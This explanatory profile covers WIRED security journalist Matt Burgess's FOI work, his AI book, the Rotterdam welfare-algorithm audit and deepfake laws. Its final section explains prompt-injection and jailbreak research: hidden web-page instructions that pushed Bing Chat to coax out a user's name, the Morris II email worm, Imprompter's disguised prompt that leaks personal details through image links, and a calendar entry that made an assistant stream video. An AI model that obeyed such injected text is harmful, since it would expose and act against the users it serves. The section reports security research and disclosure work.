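# Matt Burgess: career, books and AI reporting of a WIRED security journalist

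## Who is Matt Burgess, and how did he reach WIRED's security desk?

Matt Burgess is a British journalist who writes about cybercrime, privacy and surveillance for the technology magazine WIRED. He lives in London and joined the magazine's security desk in October 2021. He has also written about artificial intelligence. He published a short introductory book on it in 2021, helped investigate how the city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk, and has reported repeatedly on attacks against chatbots. He first specialised in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives people a right to see records that UK public bodies hold, and had built a website and written a book about it before he joined WIRED.

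The Pulitzer Center's undated contributor profile, *Matt Burgess*, lists him as a senior writer on information security, privacy and European data regulation. On the social network Bluesky, under the name *Matt Burgess (WIRED)*, he described himself in November 2025 as "Security writer", which is probably just a shorter form of the same title.

### From Forge Press to WIRED

Burgess studied journalism at the University of Sheffield, where he was editing the student newspaper, Forge Press, in 2012. The fullest account of what came next is a February 2016 interview, Noble's *FOI tips from Matt Burgess*. He took seven months to find a job after graduating, and meanwhile worked in a supermarket and spent his spare time on FOI Directory, the freedom of information website he founded in 2012.

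Burgess eventually got a job at HotSpot Media, a press agency in Birmingham. He looked for human-interest stories online and did "death knocks", which means turning up unannounced at a bereaved family's door to ask for a reaction. "It wasn't really for me," he told Noble. He then moved to London to write for trade publications on rail, oil and gas. Ahmed (2021), in *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*, adds that he was deputy editor of Factor, a technology website and digital magazine, and of several business titles at Progressive Digital Media Group. Of his jobs before WIRED, the one at Factor was closest to his current work.

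According to the Online Journalism Blog's *Tag Archives*, his side projects included editing Help Me Investigate Education, part of a crowdsourced reporting project, and starting the Northampton Data Blog, which looked at the figures behind local news.

Burgess probably joined WIRED in the second half of 2015 or the first weeks of 2016. McIntosh (2015), in a *Book Review* dated 30 July, called him a freelance journalist, and he was at WIRED by February 2016.

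Burgess was a staff writer at WIRED, then acting commissioning editor, senior editor and deputy digital editor. As senior editor he still wrote news and features, contributed to the magazine each month and sometimes hosted the weekly podcast, according to his author biography at Hachette Australia. In a biography published with *Artificial Intelligence reviewed*, Irish Tech News' review of his 2021 book, Burgess says that as deputy digital editor he helped commission and edit everything on WIRED's UK website, produced the podcast and helped with the magazine's events. He lists his interests there as cybersecurity, internet rights, privacy, transparency and data.

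The October 2021 move therefore took him from general editing back to reporting, on a beat close to the subjects in that list. Ahmed describes the beat as data, privacy, surveillance and regulation.

### How an FOI request works

A public body must by law answer a freedom of information (FOI) request, either by releasing recorded information or by giving a legal reason for refusing. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016), a five-member panel that the government appointed to review the Freedom of Information Act, set out the procedure as it then stood. The Act covers over 100,000 bodies outside Scotland, which has its own law. A body has 20 working days to reply to a written request, but may take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest in release. Some bodies have used this to delay their replies for a long time. Campaigners told the Commission that the agency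 then running prisons and probation had once granted itself twelve monthly extensions in a row.

The Act contains 24 exemptions. A few are absolute, such as the one for information from bodies that deal with security matters. Most are "qualified", which means a public body must still release the information if the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it. A body can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The limit was £600 for central government departments and £450 for other authorities, equivalent to 24 and 18 hours of staff time at £25 per hour. Bodies can refuse "vexatious" requests too, which include those that impose a disproportionate burden as well as those meant to harass.

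If a body refuses a request, the requester first asks it to reconsider (an "internal review"). The requester can then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, and after that appeal to a tribunal and, on points of law, to the higher courts.

In 2015, Burgess asked London's Metropolitan Police for the information it had given to a watchdog's inquiry into police access to journalists' phone records. Police forces had used a surveillance law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA), to view the records and identify journalists' sources. The Metropolitan Police refused his request, calling it vexatious.

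The Met gave several pages of reasons, which Turvill (2015) set out for Press Gazette in *Met Police explains why it is 'somewhat disappointing'*. In the first weeks of 2015 the force had received 16 requests about communications data, all but two of them concerning journalists. It said that each request took up the time of departments that investigate serious crime, and that disclosure could expose police tactics or informants. It also argued that the watchdog's report, which had by then been published, had met the public's need to know. These points deserve consideration, but the argument about burden has an obvious weakness, because the 16 requests came from different people and the force was counting the others' requests against each of them.

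The force upheld its refusal at internal review, but by July it had admitted that the request was not vexatious, as Turvill (2015) reported in *Met admits not 'vexatious' to ask for details*. In January 2016 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled on an unnamed complainant's request for the same material, in *Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police Service* (2016). The force had again called the request vexatious at first and later dropped that claim. It released part of the material and withheld the rest on law-enforcement grounds, which the regulator found it was entitled to do.

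### FOI Directory and the handbook

FOI Directory began as an address book of public authorities, which a reporter could use to request, for example, the same figures from every hospital trust in England. By 2021, according to Burgess, the site listed more than 10,000 authorities. He also ran a weekly newsletter and a blog on the site about changes to FOI law.

Around 2015, ten years after the Act came into force, he relaunched the site with help for people whose requests had failed. *FOI Directory updated with appeal templates and more*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes template letters for seeking an internal review, contesting a body's judgement of the public interest and making formal complaints. One template gives reporters the relevant case law to cite when they ask for a spreadsheet and get a scanned PDF that software can't sort. In the same article, Burgess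 advises reporters to do their research and perhaps try the press office first, and to keep FOI for important things that they can't get anywhere else.

Routledge published his handbook, *Freedom of Information: A Practical Guide for UK Journalists*, in June 2015. He interviewed 70 people for it, both journalists and the information officers who answer requests. The book explains the exemptions one by one, then covers how to word a request, case studies, appeals and open data, and ends with templates. "You know, it's not Harry Potter, but hopefully it's practical," he told Noble. Noble placed it between Heather Brooke's introductory *Your Right to Know* and a guide by Brendan Montague and Lucas Amin.

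McIntosh thought the book's main strength was that it made reporters want to use the law, while most training only explains the mechanics. Burgess was frank about what puts reporters off, and McIntosh lists the usual complaints: slow replies, liberal use of exemptions and expensive appeals. In response, Burgess describes kinds of request that have produced stories. In a "round robin", for instance, a reporter sends one question to many authorities and compares the answers, which can turn a dull local number, such as parking fines, into a national ranking. Burgess also advises reporters to write about refusals, which may be news themselves.

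Academics who assessed the proposal for Routledge liked the idea but questioned his choice of sources. Jane Kirtley, of the University of Minnesota, wondered why Burgess seemed to list nobody from the Guardian or the Independent, both heavy users of the Act.

*Journalist vs FOI Officer*, a set of slides Burgess prepared for FOI officers, opens with the line "It doesn't have to be a battle". He divides journalists who use the Act into "experts", who research their requests, aim them well and are likely to challenge a refusal, and "inquirers", who want a quick story, ask vaguely and seldom follow up. He says officers should seek clarification early, break down the costs when they refuse on cost, and send data in a reusable form, while journalists should do their research, read the replies and not ask for too much. Under the heading "A needless fight", he uses the Metropolitan Police's refusal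 as an example of how things go wrong.

Another deck, *FOI and Open Data*, discusses the idea that governments could make requests unnecessary by publishing more of their data without being asked. Burgess agrees that this could cut the number of requests and that it lets people reuse the data. But authorities learn from FOI requests what people actually want to know. FOI also gives people a right of appeal, which they lack when an authority chooses what to publish and can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

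### The "chilling effect" and private contractors

In July 2015, a month after the handbook appeared, the government set up the Commission to consider whether the Act gave officials enough protection and whether it cost too much to run. Journalists feared new fees and wider exemptions. In October Chris Grayling, then Leader of the House of Commons, complained that reporters were misusing the Act as a "research tool" to generate stories, as Turvill (2015) reported in *Minister Chris Grayling*. Burgess replied in the Guardian with "103 stories that prove Chris Grayling wrong", listed under that title in *FOI & EIR*, a data-journalism reading list.

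The more serious complaint about FOI was the fear of a "chilling effect", in which officials who expect their papers to become public write less down, or write less candidly. Burgess told Noble that there had been very few specific examples, "so it may be a myth". He also said that if officials were failing to document decisions, they shouldn't be, because they answer to the people who pay their wages.

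Officials argue that, before a decision, ministers need advisers who will raise unpopular options and criticise the ones ministers like. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information accepted this need for a "safe space" and thought it had to last beyond the decision. If the papers were released straight afterwards, a minister who had overruled the advice would be attacked for it, and a senior official might have to defend in public a policy he or she had opposed in private. Most such papers are never requested, but the Commission argued that this didn't help because nobody can know in advance which ones will be.

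Others shared Burgess's view of the evidence. Democratic Audit's *The Government's Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards damage* quotes the House of Commons Justice Committee, which had examined the Act a few years earlier and could not conclude "with any certainty" that it had caused a chilling effect. The article also reports that Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, said FOI had "hamstrung" government but could offer only isolated examples when pressed, one of them hypothetical.

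Still, we would expect thin evidence even if the effect were real, because a note that nobody wrote leaves no trace for a committee to find. The second part of Burgess's answer doesn't settle the matter either, since officials can have a duty to keep records and quietly neglect it. The better reply to the officials is probably that the Act already protected them fairly well. Between 2005 and 2015 central government received over 400,000 requests and used the exemption for policy-making in roughly 8,000. Only 213 of those refusals reached the Information Commissioner, who backed the department in full in 58% of cases and overruled it in 33%. The Commission read the 33% as a real risk for any official whose papers become the subject of an appeal, but very few papers got that far.

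The Commission reported on 1 March 2016 that the Act was "generally working well" and that there was no case for restricting the right of access. It rejected fees for requests, kept the public interest test for policy papers, and wanted firm deadlines for late replies and internal reviews. Some of its proposals favoured officials, including a clearer ministerial veto over disclosure and a rule that the case for secrecy does not weaken merely because ministers have taken their decision. *UK Commission Says Few Changes Needed in FOIA* (2016) reports that critics who had thought the panel was stacked against them were surprised and relieved. Matt Hancock, the minister responsible, ruled out legal changes. In his statement to Parliament, *Open and transparent government*, he also rejected new fees, saying they would reduce use of the Act, "especially" by the media.

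Burgess also wanted to extend the Act. He told students in Birmingham that when a private company runs a public service, the public should be able to make FOI requests about it, and the contract should establish that right. Many of the 29,334 people who wrote to the Commission through the campaign website 38 Degrees wanted something similar. The Commission agreed in principle. It suggested treating information about a contractor's performance as if the public authority held it, so that requesters would go to the council or department rather than the company. This would have applied only to new contracts worth at least £5 million a year, which would exclude much local outsourcing. The Commission offered the idea as an opinion, not as one of its 21 formal recommendations, and Hancock's statement did not mention contractors.

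## What did he write about AI, privacy and surveillance beyond chatbot security?

### The 2021 book on AI

Burgess's second book, *Artificial Intelligence: How Machine Learning Will Shape the Next Decade* (2021), is a 208-page pocket guide for beginners that Random House Business published in a series of WIRED guides. Machine learning software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. According to the publisher's description, Burgess explains how AI works, what it has already produced and where it might lead, and he asks whether machines can become as intelligent as people. He also covers how hackers can attack machine learning systems, how the systems tend to discriminate against particular groups, and how governments can misuse them.

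Irish Tech News called the book "informative and readable" and recommended it to new or general readers. The reviewer thought Burgess had covered the main developments of the past 60 years, but treated the book as a primer for Cade Metz's deeper account of the same subject. The brief review doesn't examine any of Burgess's explanations in detail.

The book came out more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is now mostly useful as a record of what a general reader could learn about AI in 2021. The publisher's examples of what AI had achieved were voice recognition and self-driving cars. The list of harms is less dated, and two years after the book came out, Burgess helped report on a city government whose machine learning system treated people differently according to their gender and command of Dutch.

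### The "Suspicion Machine" investigation

In March 2023, WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published "Suspicion Machine", about the model Rotterdam used to decide which welfare recipients to check for fraud. Lighthouse did the technical work. According to its account, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), it sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries and audited the model. It then spent six months with a team at WIRED turning the findings into four stories.

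Burgess shares the byline on one of them, "This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life", with Evaline Schot and Gabriel Geiger. The bylines appear in Pocket's *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, a reading list by two WIRED journalists. Geiger alone wrote the story about Denmark's welfare system, and Morgan Meaker wrote the one about companies that sell fraud-detection software. The main technical story, "Inside the Suspicion Machine", carries a collective credit to WIRED and Lighthouse. Dozens of people worked on it, and the credit doesn't show whether Burgess was one of them.

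His story was about the people Rotterdam investigated. The reporters traced them with the help of a local newspaper, Vers Beton. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two. The city had investigated her repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong, and she said this had damaged her mental and physical health. Andrew Couts, a senior editor at WIRED, told Pocket's readers that several of the people in the story suffered extreme stress before the city cleared them months later.

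### How Rotterdam calculated a risk score

Rotterdam investigates some of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients every year. From 2017 it used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to give each recipient a risk score that ranked them by how likely they were to break the welfare rules. Lighthouse Reports explains the calculation in its published methodology.

The city started with records of people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model used 315 inputs for each person. Many were basic facts such as age, gender, neighbourhood and marital status. Others were stranger, such as how long the person's last relationship had lasted, how many times they had emailed the city, whether they played sports, and what a caseworker had written about their appearance.

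The model was a "gradient boosting machine", which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, in which each answer determines the next question. In Rotterdam's model, a person gets a value from each tree after at most nine questions. A single tree predicts poorly, so the training software adds trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To score someone, the model combines the values from all 500 of its trees and scales the result to between 0 and 1. Readers can try the model on the website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*.

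Officials ranked all the recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. A tenth of 30,000 is 3,000, but the city selected only about 1,000 people a year on average. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city set the number of invitations each year and could pass over anyone it had investigated recently, which may explain part of the difference.

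Some of those selected only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. A city employee, not the model, then decided whether the person had broken the rules. Feathers wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but this seems to be a mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, reported that thousands of people were investigated and hundreds lost their benefits.

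### How the reporters got the model

In response to Lighthouse's first request, Rotterdam released the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations of the model and the handbook its data scientists used. The code shows how the city built the model, but Lighthouse also needed the finished model file to score people. After months of negotiation and facing a possible court case, the city agreed to release the file in autumn 2022.

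The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of how each input was distributed. When the reporters opened the code behind the charts, they found the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city admitted "this should not have happened" and asked Lighthouse to delete them. Lighthouse took legal advice and decided to keep the records until it had published, because the system had put thousands of people under investigation.

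No other city released as much, though Lighthouse contacted dozens. Feathers, who reports on similar systems in the United States, argues that FOI laws work badly for algorithms that governments buy from private companies. Agencies there regularly refuse his requests, claiming the information is a trade secret. Burgess had raised a similar problem with private contractors years earlier.

### What the audit found

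Lighthouse mainly wanted to know whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. It counted a person as flagged if their score was in the top 10 percent, and ran two tests.

The simpler test is called statistical parity. The model passes if P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0), where d = 1 means the model flags a person and G is the person's group. For gender, the test compares the share of women flagged with the share of men flagged. But if the shares differ, the cause could be something other than gender, such as the women in the data being younger.

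The second test, controlled statistical parity, deals with this by holding everything else equal: P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c), where C stands for a person's other characteristics. Lighthouse made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both, so any difference in the scores had to come from gender.

On this second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Language had a larger effect, with the model flagging about 2.2 times as many people when Lighthouse gave everyone poor Dutch as when it gave everyone good Dutch. The results for parents show why both tests were necessary. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend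 to share.

The effects also added up. Changing everyone in the data to a migrant mother made the model flag more than five times as many people as changing everyone to a single Dutch man.

According to the city's own evaluation, age was the most important input. Younger people got higher scores, and those under 27 got the highest, but the training data included only 52 people in that group. A representative sample would have had about 880.

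These differences don't by themselves prove that the model was unfair. If one group breaks the rules more often, a model that predicts rule-breaking should give that group higher scores. To check this, Lighthouse needed the results of each investigation, which the city withheld. Without them, Lighthouse couldn't tell, for instance, whether women with a given score had broken the rules as often as men with the same score.

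Even the missing results might not have settled the question. Rotterdam had chosen some of the people in its training data through anonymous tips or themed checks, which could target, say, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Officials who investigate a group more will find more fraud in it. The evidence on language is the strongest. A person's command of Dutch changed the score when everything else was equal, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

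The model was also not very accurate. According to internal documents, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. When Rotterdam chose at random, it found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to this hit rate, roughly 32 of every 100 people the model picked had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% is right, but the model was still a poor basis for searching someone's home.

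Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said they were consistent with its own tests. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but the city confirmed it had not used the script. It suspended the model in 2021, according to Lighthouse, or early 2022, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city has since given up on building a better model because it could not rule out bias. According to the register, the algorithm did not process age, but the city's own evaluation contradicts this.

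### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Burgess has reported on sexual deepfakes, and interviewed Stephen Casper, a graduate student at MIT, for a story about deepfake video abuse. "This ecosystem is built on the back of open-source models," Casper told him, as quoted by MIT News. Casper said that often someone builds an app on an open-source model, and other people then use the app.

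Kamachee, Casper and colleagues present the evidence for this in their December 2025 paper, *Video Deepfake Abuse*. They focus on "open-weight" models, which are trained models that developers publish for anyone to download, run and change.

For their main historical comparison, they use two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed explicit pictures from the training data and blocked explicit prompts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights that August, after training it on web data that included pornography. Anyone who downloaded the model could easily turn off its built-in filter. A month later, a tool called DreamBooth let users teach such a model someone's face from three to five photographs. Dozens of "nudify" apps that need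 no technical skill followed. By September 2023, 34 providers of such images were attracting over 24 million visitors a month.

Kamachee and colleagues checked whether the same was happening with video by counting how often ten popular families of open-weight video models came up in searches of Reddit and Civitai, a site where people share modified models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the search results in sexual Reddit forums and 16% in general ones. On Civitai and an archive of it, its share was 62% for sexual model variants and 41% for others.

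These numbers show that a few models dominate, but they are weaker evidence that Wan is especially attractive to abusers. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan made up 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the rest, so it may simply be popular. The counts also cover all sexual content, on the assumption that people make non-consensual content with the same models. Because the ten families were all open-weight, the counts don't measure abuse from closed models, though there is certainly some. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) mentions people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to put others, including children, into bathing suits. Still, a company can fix a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

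By December 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all had laws against sexual deepfakes. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (IAPP, *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*). Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces this requirement, has warned 12 nudify websites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026).

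The UK had already made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, and creating them has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. A further law, which received final approval in April, criminalises making or supplying nudification tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Parts of a British Act often take effect some time after it becomes law, so these measures may not all apply yet.

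The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Developers may still sell a system if it has "adequate technical safeguards" against making such images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

If Casper is right about where the apps come from, laws against the tools should do more than laws that only require platforms to take images down. The difficult case is probably a general-purpose open-weight model, because users can remove the developer's safeguards, as they did with Stable Diffusion. Bans on tools can also go too far. xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology, and Masnick, who has no sympathy for the apps or for Musk, thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional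 because it is so broad.

### Scam compounds and Starlink

Much of Burgess's recent work is about organised online fraud. On 14 November 2025 he posted on Bluesky a story he had written with a colleague about a US warrant that ordered SpaceX to seize and disable Starlink satellite internet devices and accounts at a scam compound in Myanmar. According to his summary, an FBI affidavit linked at least nine of the devices to a cryptocurrency scam that had stolen $6 million.

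Scam compounds are sites where criminal gangs hold people captive and force them to defraud strangers online. Earlier in 2025, Burgess had reported that compounds in Myanmar, which held tens of thousands of people, were using Starlink for internet access. According to a post he shared, the affidavits cite this reporting. Investigators had evidently read it and found it useful, though they might have sought the warrant anyway.

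Two days before the Starlink story, he posted about a new US "Scam Center Strike Force" and a Google lawsuit against 25 people over scam text messages, including fake parcel-delivery notices. Google alleges the defendants used Lighthouse (unrelated to the newsroom), a service that supplies ready-made tools for tricking people into giving away personal details.

On the same day, Burgess shared a Guardian story about a plan to give every school in England AI-generated attendance targets and asked, "*Why* does it need to be AI-generated?"

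## How did the security of generative AI become a regular subject for him?

Burgess joined WIRED's security desk about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and he had already warned in his 2021 book that hackers could attack machine learning systems. The subject grew quickly in 2023, when companies began connecting chatbots to web search, email and other software. These connections let an attacker who controlled a chatbot's output do more than make it produce offensive text. Burgess wrote at least three stories about such attacks between May 2023 and October 2024. The details below come from the research behind those stories.

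### How a prompt injection works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Its maker trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a phishing website. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make the chatbot answer requests it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text given to the system that acts as an instruction and overrides what its developer or user asked for.

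*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the user's role. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the prompt injections the paper studies. These injections may not break any rule about content. For example, loading an image is harmless for a chatbot unless the image's web address contains the user's private details.

Vice uses the terms differently, calling a user's jailbreak a "direct" prompt injection. It mentions Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who used one to discover the initial instructions of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in something the system reads, such as a web page, email or document.

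Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to finish with a joke about vegetables. The user can't see this line, but the software includes it when it combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one text, from which the model generates its reply. The model has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in that text reliably separates the page author's words from the user's. The developer can add a label saying that the page is only data, but the label is just more text. The user may therefore get a good summary with a vegetable joke at the end.

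The security researcher Johann Rehberger did much the same with a YouTube video whose transcript contained new instructions, according to Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise the video, it began normally, then reached the instructions and made a bad joke about atoms.

Older software had a similar weakness. In an "SQL injection", a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart.

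### From forbidden answers to stolen data

In April 2023 the security company Adversa AI published a jailbreak that worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing and Anthropic's Claude. WIRED covered the company's work that month. SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, summarized the story in *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, which reports that Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, broke GPT-4 in a couple of hours when it came out in March. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* also credits WIRED. Neither article names the reporter, so the story may not be by Burgess.

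The prompt in Adversa AI's *Universal LLM Jailbreak* disguises a forbidden request as a game between two fictional characters, and words it so that simple filters miss it. The company used it to ask how to hotwire a car. Claude had resisted many tricks that worked on ChatGPT, but this one succeeded. Bing explained hotwiring without any jailbreak, so Adversa asked it how to make an illegal drug. Bing refused until the company added the jailbreak.

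These were single examples, and Adversa reports no success rates and no response from the chatbots' makers. It sells AI security services, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. It admits that people can find hotwiring instructions online anyway. Its better argument is that the same kind of manipulation would do real damage once businesses relied on these models to make decisions.

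Burgess's story of 25 May 2023 was about indirect prompt injection. ronjor's forum post *The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing* (2023) gives the story's title, date and byline. The research behind the story was already public, and the programmer Simon Willison had written about it by 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in a page on their own computer, telling the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. One of the team then played a user who asked about the weather. Bing answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name,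 it offered him a link that contained the name in scrambled form and could send it to an attacker if he clicked.

The researchers had set the goal but hadn't scripted any of these questions. They also found that Bing ended the chat if a user typed a jailbreak, but let similar text through when it came from a web page.

For other tests they built mock assistants on GPT-4, with access to invented emails, contacts and websites. A malicious email made one assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them. Another assistant saved the attacker's instructions in its memory and followed them again in a later session. The team had less success with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, because its suggestions depended heavily on the rest of the program.

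Greshake and colleagues reported the flaws to OpenAI and Microsoft. They didn't put any instructions on a public page, where they might have reached other people. They showed that indirect injection was possible in a real product, but didn't measure how often the attacks worked. They expected a clear-cut defence to be difficult, and compared the existing approach to a game of whack-a-mole.

### A worm that spreads by email

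A year later Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi developed the email attack into a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. They named it Morris II after the worm a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988. They gave their demonstration and study exclusively to WIRED, according to IT Brew (2024), and Burgess announced the story on the social network Nostr. The post is evidence that he wrote it, though it doesn't include the byline.

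*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an attack on an assistant that answers email automatically. Before writing a reply, the assistant searches the user's stored emails for the most relevant ones and gives them to the model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The attacker sends an email containing the malicious text, and the assistant stores it. Later, somebody else writes to the same user. If the assistant picks the attacker's email as background, the model copies the malicious text into its reply, along with email addresses and phone numbers from the user's other messages. The second person's assistant stores the reply and can spread the text further, all without anyone having to click on anything.

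Cohen and colleagues write this as G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x. G is the model, x is the malicious text, and w and y are the ordinary text around it. The sign ‖ joins pieces of text, and the payload is the harmful part of the output, such as the stolen addresses. The malicious text spreads because x is in both the input and the output.

They tested the worm with 50 real emails from one of their own accounts, using GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. To estimate how fast it would spread, they multiplied two probabilities: that the assistant would retrieve the malicious email, and that the model would then both copy the text and leak data. A larger number of background emails raised the first probability but tended to lower the second. The results for Gemini were:

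| Background emails | Malicious email retrieved | Text copied and data leaked | Worm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 emails |

With GPT-4, the attack also worked best in the middle of the range. In a second version, the researchers hid the instruction in a picture attached to an advertisement. An assistant running on LLaVA, an open model, had classed the original advertisement as spam but marked the altered one for forwarding.

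Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google before publishing. In January 2024 Google classified the findings as "intended behavior", though its AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in Google's own systems, later asked to meet the researchers. Google's classification had some merit, because the researchers say that Morris II doesn't exploit a bug in the AI services, and much of the danger comes from an email program that stores untrusted messages and sends replies without the user's approval.

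The test was also very different from a real outbreak. The researchers wrote the email program themselves and used virtual machines on their laptops. A user who checked each draft would probably notice the strange text, and few assistants were fully automatic in early 2024. Cohen and colleagues revised the study in January 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the later tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five of the messages the assistant generated compromised another assistant. This was a better test than 50 emails from one academic, but it still took place in a controlled system.

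### Stealing details from a real chatbot

In October 2024 Burgess covered an attack that worked on a chatbot in public use. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, names him as the story's author. *Imprompter*, a paper by Fu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes the attack.

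In their example, someone finds a prompt online that is supposed to improve a job application letter but looks like gibberish in several languages. When the person pastes it into the chat, the model picks out personal details from the conversation and puts them in the web address of an image. The browser sends those details to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. The reply looks empty because the image is a single transparent pixel.

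Here the victim enters the malicious text without knowing what it does. An attacker could also put the same text in a web page or email for an assistant to read.

The researchers produced the gibberish by starting with a malicious instruction in plain English. Their software replaced pieces of it step by step, searching for versions that still worked but that a person couldn't understand. The software needed a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine the model's output, to choose the replacements, so the researchers used a model that the French company Mistral had published for anyone to download. They then tried the finished prompt on LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, which ran on a similar model.

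Fu and colleagues give a success rate of nearly 80% in their abstract, but their results on LeChat itself were more mixed. They tested the attack on 25 conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, adding fake personal details where the real ones had been removed. LeChat produced a working image address every time. About 70% of the items it sent were personal information, and these made up 41% of the personal information in the conversations. Each conversation contained 7.4 personal details on average, so the attacker would typically have got about three.

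That is still a serious leak, and the 70% is a low estimate because the prompt also asked for the subject of the conversation, which was counted as a wrong answer. The plain English version produced a working address in only 44% of conversations, so the disguised prompt was both more reliable and harder to recognise. The attack was less reliable elsewhere. On ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, one of the two disguised prompts extracted no personal information.

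The researchers told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. The company rated it as medium severity and fixed it four days later by stopping LeChat from loading outside images. The ChatGLM team began work on the problem only after several attempts to reach them.

### What happened next

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the system can do. An AI agent can produce text and also take actions, such as sending email or using other software. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an attack in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar entry. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened the video-calling app Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user.

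The attacks had moved from producing forbidden text to stealing data and then to triggering unwanted actions, partly because the products had changed. Greshake and colleagues had already made a mock assistant send emails in early 2023, but few real assistants could send emails at the time.

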